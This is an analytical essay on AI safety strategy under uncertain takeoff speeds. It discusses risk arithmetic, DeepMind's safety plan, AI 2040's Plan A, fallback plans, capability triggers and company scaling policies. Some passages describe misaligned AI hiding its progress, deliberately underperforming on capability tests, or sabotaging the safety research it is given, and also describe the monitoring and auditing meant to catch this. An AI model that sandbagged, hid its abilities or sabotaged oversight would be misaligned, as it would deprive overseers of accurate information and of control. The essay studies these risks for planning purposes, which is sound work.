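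This is good advice wherever developers can find a safeguard that takes little effort and works at any speed. The reasoning is closer to the cryptographers' argument than to the argument about adversaries, since it holds even if nobody is selecting the speed. With an automatic stop, developers no longer have to assume how fast the AI will improve, but they do have to assume that they can measure its improvement, and a misaligned AI might hide its progress. Yudkowsky concedes that the system might fail for some other reason, but he considers that better than a system that does harm even when it works as intended. LessWrong's page on the security mindset recommends arguments with few assumptions, each of them very certain. By that standard, replacing the assumption about speed is worthwhile only if developers can measure improvement more reliably than they can predict it.

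A safeguard that works in a fast takeoff may still fail in a slow one. Takeoff speeds don't form a simple scale from easy to hard, unlike attackers in cryptography, where a code that resists a strong attacker also resists weaker ones. Cotton-Barratt and Ord expect a slow takeoff to leave many developers with powerful AI, because competitors would have time to catch up. A precaution that only the leading company takes might therefore be enough in a fast takeoff but not in a slow one. If a safeguard is expensive or helps at only some speeds, the planner still needs to know how likely each speed is.

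### Where extra effort helps most

Shlegeris's argument about harder cases has a simple mathematical form. Let *x* be the progress that safety researchers have made on a scenario and *d* the difficulty of the problem there. He supposes that the chance of success, *s*, is a logistic function of the difference:

*s* = 1 / (1 + e^(*d* − *x*))

The graph is S-shaped. When the problem is much harder than the progress made so far, success is nearly hopeless and a little more work changes almost nothing. When progress is far ahead of difficulty, success is nearly assured and more work again changes little. The odds of success, *s*/(1 − *s*), equal e^(*x* − *d*), so each unit of progress multiplies the odds by about 2.7. The slope of the curve gives the benefit of a small amount of extra progress:

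d*s*/d*x* = *s*(1 − *s*)

This is 0.25 at even odds and 0.0099 when the chance of success is 1 or 99 percent. The same small step therefore does about 25 times as much good at even odds as at either extreme.

To compare scenarios, a planner multiplies the slope by each scenario's probability. The invented example with three takeoff speeds gives these results:

| Scenario | Probability (*p*) | Chance of success (*s*) | Gain per unit of progress, for small steps: *p* × *s*(1 − *s*) | Fall in total risk if the odds of success rise tenfold |
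|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow takeoff | 70% | 95% | 0.033 | 3.1 points |
| Middling takeoff | 20% | 80% | 0.032 | 3.5 points |
| Fast takeoff | 10% | 10% | 0.009 | 4.3 points |

Fast takeoff contributes more than half of the total risk in this example, but a small improvement to the plan does the least good there. The gain from a small improvement equals the scenario's contribution to total risk multiplied by the plan's chance of success in that scenario. For fast takeoff, this is 9 points times 0.1, or 0.9 points. If the plan's chance of failure in a fast takeoff were 99 percent instead of 90, the scenario would contribute even more to total risk, but the gain would fall to about 0.1 points.

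Large improvements reverse the order. If a precaution multiplied the odds of success by ten, it would lower total risk most in the fast scenario, because the other two have little risk of failure left to remove. A researcher with a modest addition to existing methods should therefore apply it to slow or middling takeoff, while someone with a plausible idea for a radically better safeguard might do more good by preparing for fast takeoff. Both conclusions assume that the logistic curve is roughly right, and nobody has measured it for AI safety.

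Yudkowsky used the same curve to argue for giving up on some projects. In his MIRI dialogue *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, an investor asks a security professional to advise a careless company that is building drones to trade goods. The investor hopes to raise its chance of a secure product from 0 to 10 percent. The professional replies that the odds are more like 1,000,000 to 1 against, and that good advice might improve them to 200,000 to 1. The chance of success would rise fivefold but still be only 0.0005 percent. If the company had started with a 15 percent chance, the same fivefold improvement in its odds would have raised that chance to 47 percent.

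People who agree about the curve may therefore choose to work on opposite kinds of scenarios. Shlegeris notes that many prominent alignment researchers put the chance of an AI catastrophe well below 50 percent, and so concentrate on scenarios worse than they expect. Someone who considers catastrophe very likely should look for scenarios better than they expect. If they think a plan is almost certain to fail in a fast takeoff, it may be better to work on slow takeoff.

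People who work on a hopeful scenario can easily come to believe in it. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, an investor proposes to assume that the bad news is false, since she can succeed only if it is. The professional answers that someone might do this once in a lifetime, but that doing it repeatedly is madness because the improbable assumptions accumulate. For example, a developer's plan might assume a slow takeoff, which has a probability of 70 percent, and also easy alignment and government cooperation, which each have a probability of 30 percent. If the three are independent, the probability that all of them hold is only 6.3 percent.

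The opposite mistake is to assume a fast takeoff will happen because one works on that scenario. Cotton-Barratt and Ord illustrate this with neuromorphic AI, which imitates the brain. Someone who assumes a fast takeoff would reject it because it would probably be harder to understand and control than AI with a clearer structure. They would overlook that this difficulty may also slow the AI's self-improvement, making a fast takeoff less likely. In the three-scenario example, suppose that choosing neuromorphic AI raised the chance of failure in a fast takeoff from 90 to 95 percent but moved 5 percentage points of probability from fast to slow takeoff. Total risk would fall from 16.5 to 12.5 percent.

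### Neglected scenarios

The calculation so far assumes that a month of work produces the same progress in every scenario. Cotton-Barratt and Ord favor working on fast takeoff because, they say, a month of work produces more progress there, since fewer people will ever have the chance to work on that problem. If it produced four times as much, the gain from preparing for fast takeoff would rise from 0.009 to 0.036, moving that scenario from last place to first. It would rank first at any multiple above about 3.7.

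Diminishing returns could produce such a difference. Suppose that each doubling of the total work on a scenario brings the same amount of progress. An extra month of work then brings four times as much progress in a scenario that will receive a quarter of the work. Takeoff speed matters because the total includes future work. If a slow takeoff multiplied safety work by hundreds, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord think it might, preparing for a fast takeoff would be the better choice even if the plan had only a 1 percent chance of success in one. At that chance of success, effort would need to produce about 34 times as much progress in a fast takeoff as in a slow one.

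One reader of the essay asked whether its conclusion depended on how likely success was in each kind of takeoff, and therefore on where each fell on the S-shaped curve. Another participant replied that this called for only a modest adjustment, because the existing arguments about the difficulty of alignment were too weak to establish anyone's position on the curve. This participant thought planners should therefore spread their estimates over a wide range of difficulties. The participant also thought the curve made more sense with work plotted on a logarithmic horizontal axis, in which case extra work probably does more good near the left end than in the middle.

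Suppose, for example, that the odds of success are proportional to the total work, and that nine units of work give a 50 percent chance of success. After one unit, the chance is 10 percent, and the next bit of work adds 9 percentage points per unit. After nine units, the next bit adds only about 2.8 points per unit. In this case, work raises the chance of success most at the beginning, when the problem is furthest from solved.

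This reply doesn't help if something other than a lack of research would cause the failure. In a fast takeoff, a company might have no time to apply a safeguard, or might ignore it to stay ahead of a rival. More research would then help little, even if few people had worked on the problem. Doubts about whether today's research will apply to future AI also count against early work on slow takeoff. They favour preparing for slow takeoff only if early research is less likely to apply to a fast one. The opposite seems at least as plausible, since AI in a fast takeoff that starts soon may resemble today's systems.

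### Short timelines and the division of labour

Recent writing on priorities has mostly been about *timelines* (the time until advanced AI arrives) rather than the speed of takeoff. The two are connected. According to Forethought's note, takeoff is likely to be slower if AI arrives later, partly because companies will probably automate the fastest kinds of AI improvement first. Also, if each improvement is hard to make, AI will take longer to arrive and advance more slowly afterwards.

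In *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney weighs preparing for advanced AI to arrive early against preparing for it to arrive late. Early arrival is more neglected, the AI and the political situation are easier to predict in that case, and it is easier to switch from early to late preparations than the reverse. But many people in AI safety are young and will have more influence later, and some work, such as building a movement or negotiating a treaty, needs many steps in sequence. Delaney finds the reasons for acting on short timelines somewhat stronger. He suggests concentrating on about the 30th percentile, the date by which one thinks there is a 30 percent chance that advanced AI will have arrived.

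His "firefighting" argument is weaker than it looks. He argues that if catastrophe is unlikely overall, much of the risk probably comes from unusually short timelines, so people who want to prevent catastrophe should focus on those. But as the three-scenario example showed, the scenario with most of the risk may not be the one where effort helps most. The argument about switching is stronger, and it also applies to takeoff speed. Researchers who prepare for a fast takeoff can change course if progress turns out to be slow, but once a fast takeoff has begun, it is too late to prepare for it.

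In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, Ord recommends hedging against the early arrival of transformative AI by putting somewhat more effort into preparing for it than its probability alone would justify, since the world will be least prepared for it. He thinks governments, academics and civil society hedge too little. AI safety specialists already hedge a great deal, and he suspects that some are now betting on early arrival instead. They may therefore undervalue work that takes five years or more to have an effect. A book, for example, takes about five years, and Ord sees roughly a 1 in 5 chance that transformative AI will arrive before then, so the risk of being too late removes only about a fifth of the book's expected value. He acknowledges that the neglect of safety work today can matter more than this reduction.

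In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Wiblin (2026) interviewed Ord about the same question for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. According to Wiblin's summary, Ord agreed that work on short timelines is more concrete and more neglected but still wanted a balanced portfolio.

Long projects may still be useful if AI arrives early. Nesov (2025) argues in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research* that people could hand unfinished research to capable AI systems, which might quickly finish work that would have taken humans decades. Without such a start, people would have to rely more on the AI's own judgement about what to study. Handing over research works best if the AI is trustworthy, because a misaligned one could sabotage the work, and researchers might have little time to check its results in a fast takeoff.

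The best allocation also depends on the goal. Forethought's note concludes that efforts to prevent an AI takeover have the most leverage if advanced AI is two to ten years away, while efforts to improve a future without a takeover have the most leverage if it is more than ten years away. This conclusion rests on fragile estimates, and the note's two contributors, William MacAskill and Mia Taylor, differed widely on some of them. For a scenario in which AI research is automated by 2027 and the world avoids a takeover and several other disasters, Taylor put the chance that people with good enough values would hold power at 57 percent, and MacAskill put it at 16 percent. They add that they might have ranked the timelines differently if they had made their estimates on another day.

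People who agree on every probability may still do best to specialise. Delaney would have employees of leading AI companies and officials in key government posts focus on very short timelines, and secondary-school students on longer ones, because only the first group can act now. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, divides the problem by political will instead. Plan A assumes strong international cooperation and about ten years for safety work, while Plan C assumes only that a leading company can use a lead of two to nine months. Researchers can divide these cases among themselves, and some of their work will apply to more than one. Forethought notes that work aimed at short timelines also builds a community of researchers who could turn to other problems if AI arrives later.

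A field that divides its work in this way needs to know where people are already working. Delaney says it would be interesting to analyse how much of the safety community's effort goes to each timeline. The advantage of working on a neglected scenario shrinks as more people work on it. In the three-scenario example, slow takeoff again becomes the better choice for small improvements if fast takeoff comes to receive more than about a quarter as much total work as slow takeoff. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought in 2014 that safety researchers were already sensibly focused on fast takeoff. If Ord is right that today's specialists may be overinvested in early arrival, a newcomer can't assume that the more alarming scenario is still neglected.

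## Plans built on an assumption about takeoff speed

Researchers can divide scenarios among themselves, but a company or government has to act on a single plan, and most published plans depend on some assumption about how AI will progress. Google DeepMind's plan relies on AI improving in steps small enough to test. The AI Futures Project expects AI to improve too quickly for such testing unless governments intervene, so its plan calls for slowing AI down. Both plans could fail in a fast takeoff, for different reasons.

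### What Google DeepMind assumes

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, by Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), is Google DeepMind's plan for preventing advanced AI from causing severe harm. It rests on five assumptions:

1. Developers will keep using today's general approach, in which AI systems learn from growing amounts of data and computing power.
2. AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level.
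3. Nobody knows when highly capable AI will arrive, but it could plausibly be by 2030.
4. AI that automates research could set off a feedback loop of ever faster progress.
5. General capabilities will improve fairly smoothly as the inputs to AI development (computing power, data and research effort) increase.

The fifth assumption, *approximate continuity*, allows for a fast takeoff. Shah and colleagues mean that progress is smooth relative to inputs such as research effort, not necessarily over time. If AI multiplied research effort by a hundred in one month, capabilities could leap that month without violating the assumption, as long as they rose no higher than the extra effort would predict. The assumption does rule out a jump in capabilities without a matching jump in inputs, such as a slightly larger training run turning a chatbot into an AI able to do every human job. If that happened,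 Shah and colleagues think DeepMind would very likely have failed to foresee some major problem.

Continuity lets DeepMind test its methods as AI improves and correct them before the next step. Its safeguards then only have to work on systems that could plausibly arise over what the plan calls "the next several scales", not on arbitrarily capable AI. The plan therefore leaves superintelligence to later research, along with AI that edits its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and AI whose goals drift as it reasons. Some other approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but Shah and colleagues say it is unclear whether those approaches will be ready in time.

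The plan can tolerate some surprises if they are rare enough for DeepMind to deal with each one and are confined to narrow skills. An AI that suddenly became excellent at finding software flaws, but still couldn't plan a long operation, would be less dangerous than one that improved at everything at once. The plan also assumes that an AI won't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single step.

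### The evidence for continuity

Some of the evidence comes from the history of other technologies. Katja Grace and colleagues, whose work the DeepMind plan cites, looked for sudden jumps in measures that people were trying to improve. They found several worth more than a century of progress at the earlier rate. Given how widely they had searched, Grace concluded that such a jump in AI was fairly unlikely. Shah and colleagues suggest that jumps are rare because, when thousands of researchers work on a technology, they split it into many smaller problems, and a breakthrough on one still leaves overall progress limited by the others.

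AI has also improved fairly smoothly on broad tests. One study predicted models' scores to within 20 percentage points, using models trained with a tenth of the computing power. Another predicted the average error rate on 17 tasks to within 1 point, using models trained with a twentieth of the computing power. For a planner, 20 points is a large error, since an AI expected to complete 60 percent of a set of dangerous tasks might complete 80 percent.

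Performance on single tasks is harder to predict, but Shah and colleagues found only a few cases in which AI went from guessing to more than 90 percent correct in one step. In the two they describe, the newer model used at least roughly ten times as much computing power in training. Some apparent jumps come from how researchers score the tests. If a task has ten steps and a model's chance of getting each right rises from 80 to 95 percent, its chance of completing the whole task rises from 11 to 60 percent. That looks like a jump if only complete answers count, though Shah and colleagues concede that complete answers are often what matters in practice.

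Many of these studies varied the amount of computing power and kept everything else the same. They provide less evidence about new techniques, which might sharply improve models that the public already uses. They also date from a period when people did nearly all AI research. Shah and colleagues consider the evidence for continuity relatively robust, and it makes a sudden jump from ordinary scaling unlikely. But it doesn't show how much time developers will have once AI does most of the research.

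If capabilities proved less predictable than DeepMind's plan assumes, developers would need wider safety margins. DeepMind could meet an occasional surprise with an emergency effort, but Shah and colleagues think this would be too expensive as a general strategy. If progress were completely unpredictable, they say, adequate protection would be economically infeasible. They would also have to rethink the plan if a new approach to AI replaced today's. A stall in AI progress would harm the plan much less, because DeepMind would have less need for new safeguards. They call the plan exploratory and expect it to change as evidence comes in.

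### When continuity is not enough

In a fast takeoff, DeepMind's plan could fail for lack of time even if AI improves smoothly relative to inputs. Shah and colleagues hope to prevent this by using AI to speed up safety research as well. Suppose a dangerous new capability is 12 months away at the current pace, and preparing for it takes 10 months. If AI makes capabilities research ten times as fast, the capability will arrive in about five weeks. Safety researchers who also work ten times as fast will be ready a few days before that. If they work only four times as fast, they will need two and a half months.

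Shah and colleagues expect AI to speed up safety and capabilities research about equally in the near term, because both involve coding experiments and assembling data. They don't predict which will benefit more later on. If AI turns out to help capabilities research much more, they say, developers may need to invest more in applying AI to safety, but they leave how to do this to future work. Developers would most need an answer during a fast takeoff, which would leave them little time to find one.

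Relying on AI for safety research is also risky. DeepMind's plan has two lines of defence. Developers first try to train an aligned AI, and in case they fail, they also monitor the AI and restrict its access so that it can't do severe harm. A restricted but misaligned AI might still sabotage the research, and nobody could count on it to do its best when aligning its successor. Shah and colleagues therefore say that only the first line of defence allows *bootstrapping*, in which each generation of aligned AI helps to align the next. People might do much of that work themselves in a slow takeoff, but in a fast one the plan depends on bootstrapping, so in the longer run it has only one line of defence.

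### A slowdown until 2040

The AI Futures Project wants governments to prevent a fast takeoff instead of relying on safety research to keep up with one. In its scenario *AI 2040* (2026), superintelligence would arrive in 2030 if governments did nothing, but the United States and China delay it until 2040. The group recommends this course, Plan A, but does not predict it, and calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes that people can't prevent superintelligence forever but can delay it until the world is ready.

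Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the steps. Alexander wrote a small part of the scenario but is not listed as an author.

The two countries first take joint control of the supply of AI chips and track down the chips already in use. The group thinks the countries could find 98.5 percent of those. They move these chips to data centres that each side can inspect. They pause training new models while they negotiate the rest of the agreement, as hardlyworking1 explains in *Executive summary*. Training then resumes under a shared limit on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same rate. Developers must publish their algorithms and training methods.

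In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop advancing AI once it is about as capable as the most brilliant humans. Vast numbers of these AIs then work on alignment in secure data centres, while people and AIs from other companies and countries watch them. Around 2040, if researchers are very certain that the AIs are aligned, governments give the AIs the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons, though people still decide ordinary policy. The AIs develop superintelligence only after that.

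Like DeepMind's researchers, the group wants AI to advance in steps that people can test, but it doesn't expect this to happen without government action. Séb Krier, who contributed to DeepMind's plan, objected that Plan A fixes too much in advance and leaves little room for trial and error. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* argues the opposite. A slower pace would leave more time for trial and error, provided that the agreement lasts.

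The group doesn't want to slow down for much longer than this, partly because agreements between rivals tend to break down. Alexander points out that the nuclear deal with Iran lasted barely two years. A country might also have hidden the missing 1.5 percent of its chips, and the group calculates that it could use them to reach an intelligence explosion in somewhat more than a decade. And because chips and algorithms keep improving, dangerous AI may eventually need so little hardware that inspectors can't find it.

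### Plan S and the case for a longer pause

*AI 2040* also includes Plan S, which would pause AI development for much longer. Some of its supporters hope to gain more than 25 years. When a reader on LessWrong argued for harsher restrictions than Plan A's, a co-author replied that the AI Futures Project had included Plan S because it was a serious proposal and might even be better.

Another reader asked why governments willing to adopt Plan A wouldn't instead dismantle the chip industry, by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the machines those factories need. The reader estimated that rebuilding the industry and training advanced AI again would take 10 to 20 years, so a breakdown of the agreement would be much less worrying. An author called this plausibly as good as Plan A or better, but was concerned about secret projects. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips would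 give a country little advantage in a world full of data centres, but might give it a large one if everybody else had destroyed their chips. Another reply was that the world would benefit less from a pause without useful work from AI.

The same discussion raised doubts about whether governments can slow the development of algorithms at all. One critic imagined an Indian company that publishes too little about a new training technique while American regulators are busy with complaints about biased AI and about a data centre that harms fish. By the time the regulators act, other companies have copied the technique. The critic thought that such regulation would slow progress by a factor of two at most, and that governments would be much better at controlling physical objects such as chips and factories.

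The authors don't think Plan A is likely. According to Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, individual authors give it a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening. They also estimate a roughly 48 percent chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously impaired within ten years. If the first figure is the chance that governments adopt the plan, the chance that they adopt it and it lasts ten years without serious impairment is only about 2 to 8 percent. The plan may still be worth attempting, but a government that attempts it should know what would happen if it failed.

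### If the agreement breaks down

Under Plan A, AI improves mainly because it runs on more computers, while governments hold back improvements in algorithms. The plan favors this approach because computers, unlike published ideas, can be destroyed if the agreement fails. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson objects that the extra computers would make a failure far more dangerous. He compares them to highly flammable structures that a city builds to help it study an approaching fire.

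The AI Futures Project estimates that if computing power grew by a factor of *C*, an intelligence explosion would speed up by a factor of about *C*^0.7, so ten times as much computing power would make it about five times as fast. Davidson calculates that under Plan A, computing power would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. An intelligence explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would then take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

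A reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* replied that more computers wouldn't shorten the wait for an experiment's results. Luuk made a similar argument about intelligence. Such delays make a takeoff of less than a day hard to believe. But even if they stretched the takeoff to two months, there would be far less time to correct mistakes than in a year-long takeoff.

A country that broke the agreement could also gain by immediately using the many algorithms that researchers had published but the agreement had banned. By then, more companies and countries would have enough computing power to attempt an intelligence explosion, and each would have reason to go first if it feared that another was about to.

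Davidson raised the problem when he commented on a draft. The group's answer, which Zvi Mowshowitz also gives in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, is that the two countries would threaten to destroy each other's computers. Nearly all American data centres would be in Mongolia, within easy reach of China, and China's would be in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival country kept sending them permission to continue. If either country cheated, the other would withhold permission and destroy the cheater's data centres.

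Davidson doubts that this would work. Inspectors might need several days to discover a violation, and by then the intelligence explosion could be over. The cheating country might also have disabled the shutdown mechanism or sent troops to defend its data centres.

Davidson worries most that if one country broke the agreement, the other would choose not to strike. Fear of retaliation keeps the peace in nuclear deterrence, but in Plan A it could let a country cheat without being attacked. If the United States cheated, China would know that destroying American data centres would probably cost it its own. China would also fall further behind, because each country would keep a reserve of computers from before the agreement, and America's would be ten times the size of China's. To stop the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy its chip factories and robots, which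 by then would make up most of the physical economy. Davidson suggests that reliable AI systems could carry out the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then wreck an economy.

Whether Plan A reduces risk depends on how dangerous AI would be without it. Suppose that the chance of catastrophe is 5 percent if the agreement holds and 90 percent if it breaks down. These figures are invented, but the paper's 48 percent can serve as the chance of a breakdown. The total risk under Plan A is then about 46 percent. This is a great improvement for someone who thinks catastrophe is 99 percent likely without the plan, but someone who puts it at 10 percent should reject the plan. Now suppose that in half of the breakdowns, destroying the data centres returns the risk to what it would have been without the plan. Plan A would then reduce the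 risk if it would otherwise be above about 32 percent.

Davidson's alternative is to stop building chips and let algorithms improve slowly. He admits that improved algorithms leak more easily to secret projects and may produce AI that reasons in a form people can't read, while larger versions of today's systems could keep reasoning in words. But a world that limited chips first could easily build more later, whereas one that had built them would be very reluctant to destroy them. Davidson is broadly sympathetic to Plan A and unsure which course is safer, but he leans towards limiting chips first.

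### If AI progress stalls

Critics have also complained that *AI 2040* says little about what governments should do if self-improvement stalls. Alexander answers that if AI will produce only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything and none of this matters much.

The plan would impose many of its burdens at the beginning, before anyone can know whether self-improvement will stall. Governments would have to halt the training of new models and move data centres to places where a rival could bomb them. A critic on LessWrong guessed that the announcement alone would cause a stock market crash 30 to 50 percent as large as the crash from a decision to dismantle the whole chip industry. Other parts would be little burden if self-improvement stalled. A limit on capabilities has almost no effect if AI never reaches it, and a register of chips is fairly cheap to keep.

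DeepMind's plan does well if progress stalls but may fail if takeoff is fast. Plan A is meant for a world heading towards a fast takeoff, and would be a serious mistake if AI was about to stall. A planner who considers both futures moderately probable can't be satisfied with either plan alone.

### Several routes at once

One response, proposed in 2026, is to make *breadth-first* plans. A typical plan is depth-first, meaning it describes a single path from the present to safe superintelligence and depends on every step working. A breadth-first plan includes several paths that depend on different conditions, so one can succeed if another fails.

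The argument's main example is DeepMind's plan, which depends on eight listed conditions. If eight independent conditions each have a 90 percent chance of holding, the chance that all of them hold is only 43 percent. A plan that needs just one of three independent fallbacks to work can be much safer, even if each fallback is mediocre. If each fails 40 percent of the time, all three fail only 6.4 percent of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4).

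This is somewhat unfair to DeepMind. Its plan has some breadth, because monitoring and restricted access could prevent immediate harm even if training produced a misaligned AI. Some of its assumptions could also prove false without causing a disaster, for example if AI progress stalled. The 43 percent figure applies only if the eight conditions are independent. The chance that all of them hold could be as high as 90 percent if they tend to hold or fail together, or as low as 20 percent if each tends to fail when the others hold.

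### Fallbacks that fail together

A common cause helps a chain of conditions, since one piece of luck can satisfy several of them, but it makes fallbacks less useful. Suppose that a fast takeoff has a probability of 10 percent and defeats all three fallbacks at once, while each of them still fails 40 percent of the time overall. In the other 90 percent of cases, each must then fail a third of the time, because 0.1 + 0.9 × ⅓ = 0.4. If these other failures are independent, the chance that all three fallbacks fail is

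0.1 + 0.9 × (⅓)³ = 0.133

The probability that all three fallbacks fail is 13.3 percent, about twice the earlier figure, although no single fallback has become less reliable. Fast takeoff accounts for three quarters of that probability. If fast takeoff had a probability of 25 percent and each fallback still failed 40 percent of the time overall, all three would fail about 26 percent of the time.

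A fourth fallback of the same kind would reduce the chance of total failure only from 13.3 percent to 11.1 percent, and no number of them could bring it below 10 percent. A fallback that worked in half of fast takeoffs and never otherwise would fail 95 percent of the time, but adding it instead would reduce the chance of total failure to 8.3 percent. A planner who compared fallbacks only by how often each one works would therefore reject the most valuable one.

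A breadth-first plan therefore needs to be broad in the right respect. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, considers four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. In the one it favors, Off Switch and Halt, countries build the technical and legal means to restrict dangerous AI development, and later use them to stop it. In the second, an American national project races to develop advanced AI and control its development worldwide. In the third, governments take a light-touch approach, much as they do now. In the fourth, countries slow each other down by threatening sabotage.

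These four scenarios differ widely in their politics, but a fast takeoff could cause trouble in all of them. Governments that regulate lightly would probably react too late. A national project would have little time for safety research and strong reasons to keep racing. Sabotage works only if a country notices its rival's progress before the rival is too powerful to attack. Off Switch and Halt could work only if governments had built the switch before takeoff began.

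Greenblatt's Plans A to D are similarly broad, since each assumes a different amount of political will. (His Plan A is separate from the plan of the same name in *AI 2040*.) Plan A assumes international cooperation. In Plan B, the American government helps secure one to three years for safety work, while in Plan C a company uses its own lead. In Plan D, the leading company makes little effort, and perhaps 10 to 30 concerned employees do what they can with a small share of its computing power.

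Plans A and B would be hard to begin during a takeoff of a few months, because governments would need most of that time to agree on anything. If they were already in force, they might prevent a fast takeoff. Plan C is less affected than one might expect, because a company six months ahead of its rivals can stop for about six months, however fast AI has been improving. But if it notices the takeoff a month late, it will have to make a far more capable AI safe in the remaining five months. In Plan D, the employees can't stop the company, so they would have to depend on safeguards they had already persuaded it to install.

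The four plans share technical work, such as methods for monitoring an AI that nobody fully trusts, so they could also all fail for the same reason. AI might improve too quickly for those methods to work, whether the extra time comes from a treaty, a government or a company's lead.

The safety measures most likely to work in a fast takeoff are those that can be put in place beforehand and don't require new research or long negotiations once it begins. They include secure data centres, an accurate register of chips and a tested way to shut down training. In a four-month takeoff, the United States and China would have little chance of drafting a treaty and tracking down millions of chips, but they could shut down training if a way to do so already existed and somebody with the authority to use it recognised the danger in time.

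## Plans that wait for warning signs

A company that doubts a fast takeoff will happen may want to see signs of one before it does anything expensive. In an *if-then plan*, the company chooses in advance a *trigger*, an observation that commits it to a specific response. For example, it might commit to stop training larger models once its AI can do the work of its whole research staff. It then measures its AI's abilities at intervals and carries out the response if it decides the AI has met the trigger.

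The main attraction of waiting for warning signs is that a company loses less progress on average. Suppose that a fast takeoff has a 10 percent probability and that responding would set the company back a year. Responding now loses the whole year for certain, while waiting for a perfectly reliable trigger loses it only if a takeoff begins, an average loss of about five weeks. People who disagree about the odds may also be able to agree on a trigger. IFP proposes slowing automated AI research only if it crosses stated danger thresholds, and hopes that concrete thresholds will help the two sides compromise. Even someone as sceptical of an abrupt takeoff as DragonGod could accept a threshold, believing that nobody would have to act on it.

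The plan helps only if every step works during the takeoff. If measurement, comparison, decision and response each have a 90 percent chance of succeeding once the earlier steps have succeeded, the company will respond properly in about 66 percent of fast takeoffs. Suppose a proper response cuts the chance of catastrophe in a fast takeoff from 90 to 30 percent. In the three-scenario example, total risk would then fall from 16.5 to about 12.6 percent, a large gain for a plan that usually imposes little burden. But the 90 percent success rate for each step may be far too optimistic if the steps take too long.

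### Adding up the delays

Suppose that measuring, deciding and responding take *D* months in total, and that AI's measured capability doubles every *T* months. During the delay, capability grows by a factor of

2^(*D*/*T*)

If AI capability doubles every four months, which is close to Kokotajlo's figure for the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, it grows 1.7-fold during a three-month delay. If progress were ten times as fast, capability would double every 12 days and grow about 180-fold in the same three months. A company that set out to restrain an AI able to do one day's work would, by the end of the delay, have an AI able to do about nine months' work.

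The interval between tests adds to the delay. A company that tests every three months may not discover that its AI has met the trigger until almost three months later. If it then needs three more months to respond, it must set the trigger at least 2.8 times below the dangerous level at the ordinary pace of progress, and about 33,000 times below it at ten times that pace. But if progress stayed at the ordinary pace, AI would meet the lower trigger five years before it became dangerous, so the company could hardly treat meeting it as a sign that a takeoff had begun.

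Takeoff would probably not reach ten times the ordinary pace at once, so an early trigger could still leave enough time to respond. In the earlier example, the first doubling took four months and each later one was 30 percent shorter. If the company takes three months to respond, the AI will improve about twofold in that time with a trigger met after the first doubling, and about eightfold with one met after the third. If the AI meets the trigger after the fifth doubling, all the remaining doublings will take less than two and a half months, so the takeoff will be over before the company responds.

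An early trigger also produces more false alarms. Suppose AI would meet it in 90 percent of fast takeoffs and 30 percent of other futures. If a fast takeoff has a probability of 10 percent, only a quarter of the alarms would be genuine. With a later trigger that AI would meet in 90 percent of fast takeoffs but only 5 percent of other futures, two thirds of the alarms would be genuine. A company could use both, testing more often and tightening security at the early trigger, and halting training only at the later one.

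### What to measure

A trigger needs a measure that people trust. OpenAI proposed in late 2026 that developers agree on a series of capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before crossing each one. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, the company suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges two problems with this measure: it is hard to compare between companies, and it misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. An AI could therefore become much better at research while its perplexity stayed the same.

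Companies also have a reason to make their AI look weak if a high score would slow them down. Lifland and colleagues worry that a company might train its models to underperform on tests of AI research. They suggest that auditors train the models further on such tasks to bring out hidden ability, and use AI to search the company's research for signs of deliberate underperformance. A misaligned AI might also underperform on its own, which would be harder to detect because no employee would have planned it.

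### Safety margins in company policies

Several AI companies have published policies that contain triggers, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared 12 of them. Nine companies set capability thresholds, nine stated conditions for halting a model's release, and eight stated conditions for halting development. In a takeoff, conditions for halting development would matter more than conditions for halting release, because a company can use a model to speed up its own research without releasing the model.

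Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, included explicit safety margins. Anthropic committed to testing its models every three months and each time their *effective compute* (the computing power used in training, adjusted for better algorithms) grew fourfold. It aimed for the tests to give warning when a model had about a sixth of the effective compute at which it might become dangerous.

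If effective compute doubled every four months, a sixfold increase would take a little over ten months. In the worst case, a model would meet the trigger just after a test and Anthropic would find out three months later, leaving about seven months to respond. At ten times that pace, the same increase would take 31 days. The next test would come after 24 days, when effective compute had grown fourfold, leaving Anthropic a week to respond. Tying tests to effective compute makes them more frequent as progress speeds up, but it doesn't make people faster at running tests or installing safeguards.

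Anthropic also originally promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It dropped this unconditional pledge in version 3.0, in February 2026. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal commentary from inside the company, notes that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Anthropic later clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, but that freedom doesn't commit it to pausing, so it can't serve as a trigger.

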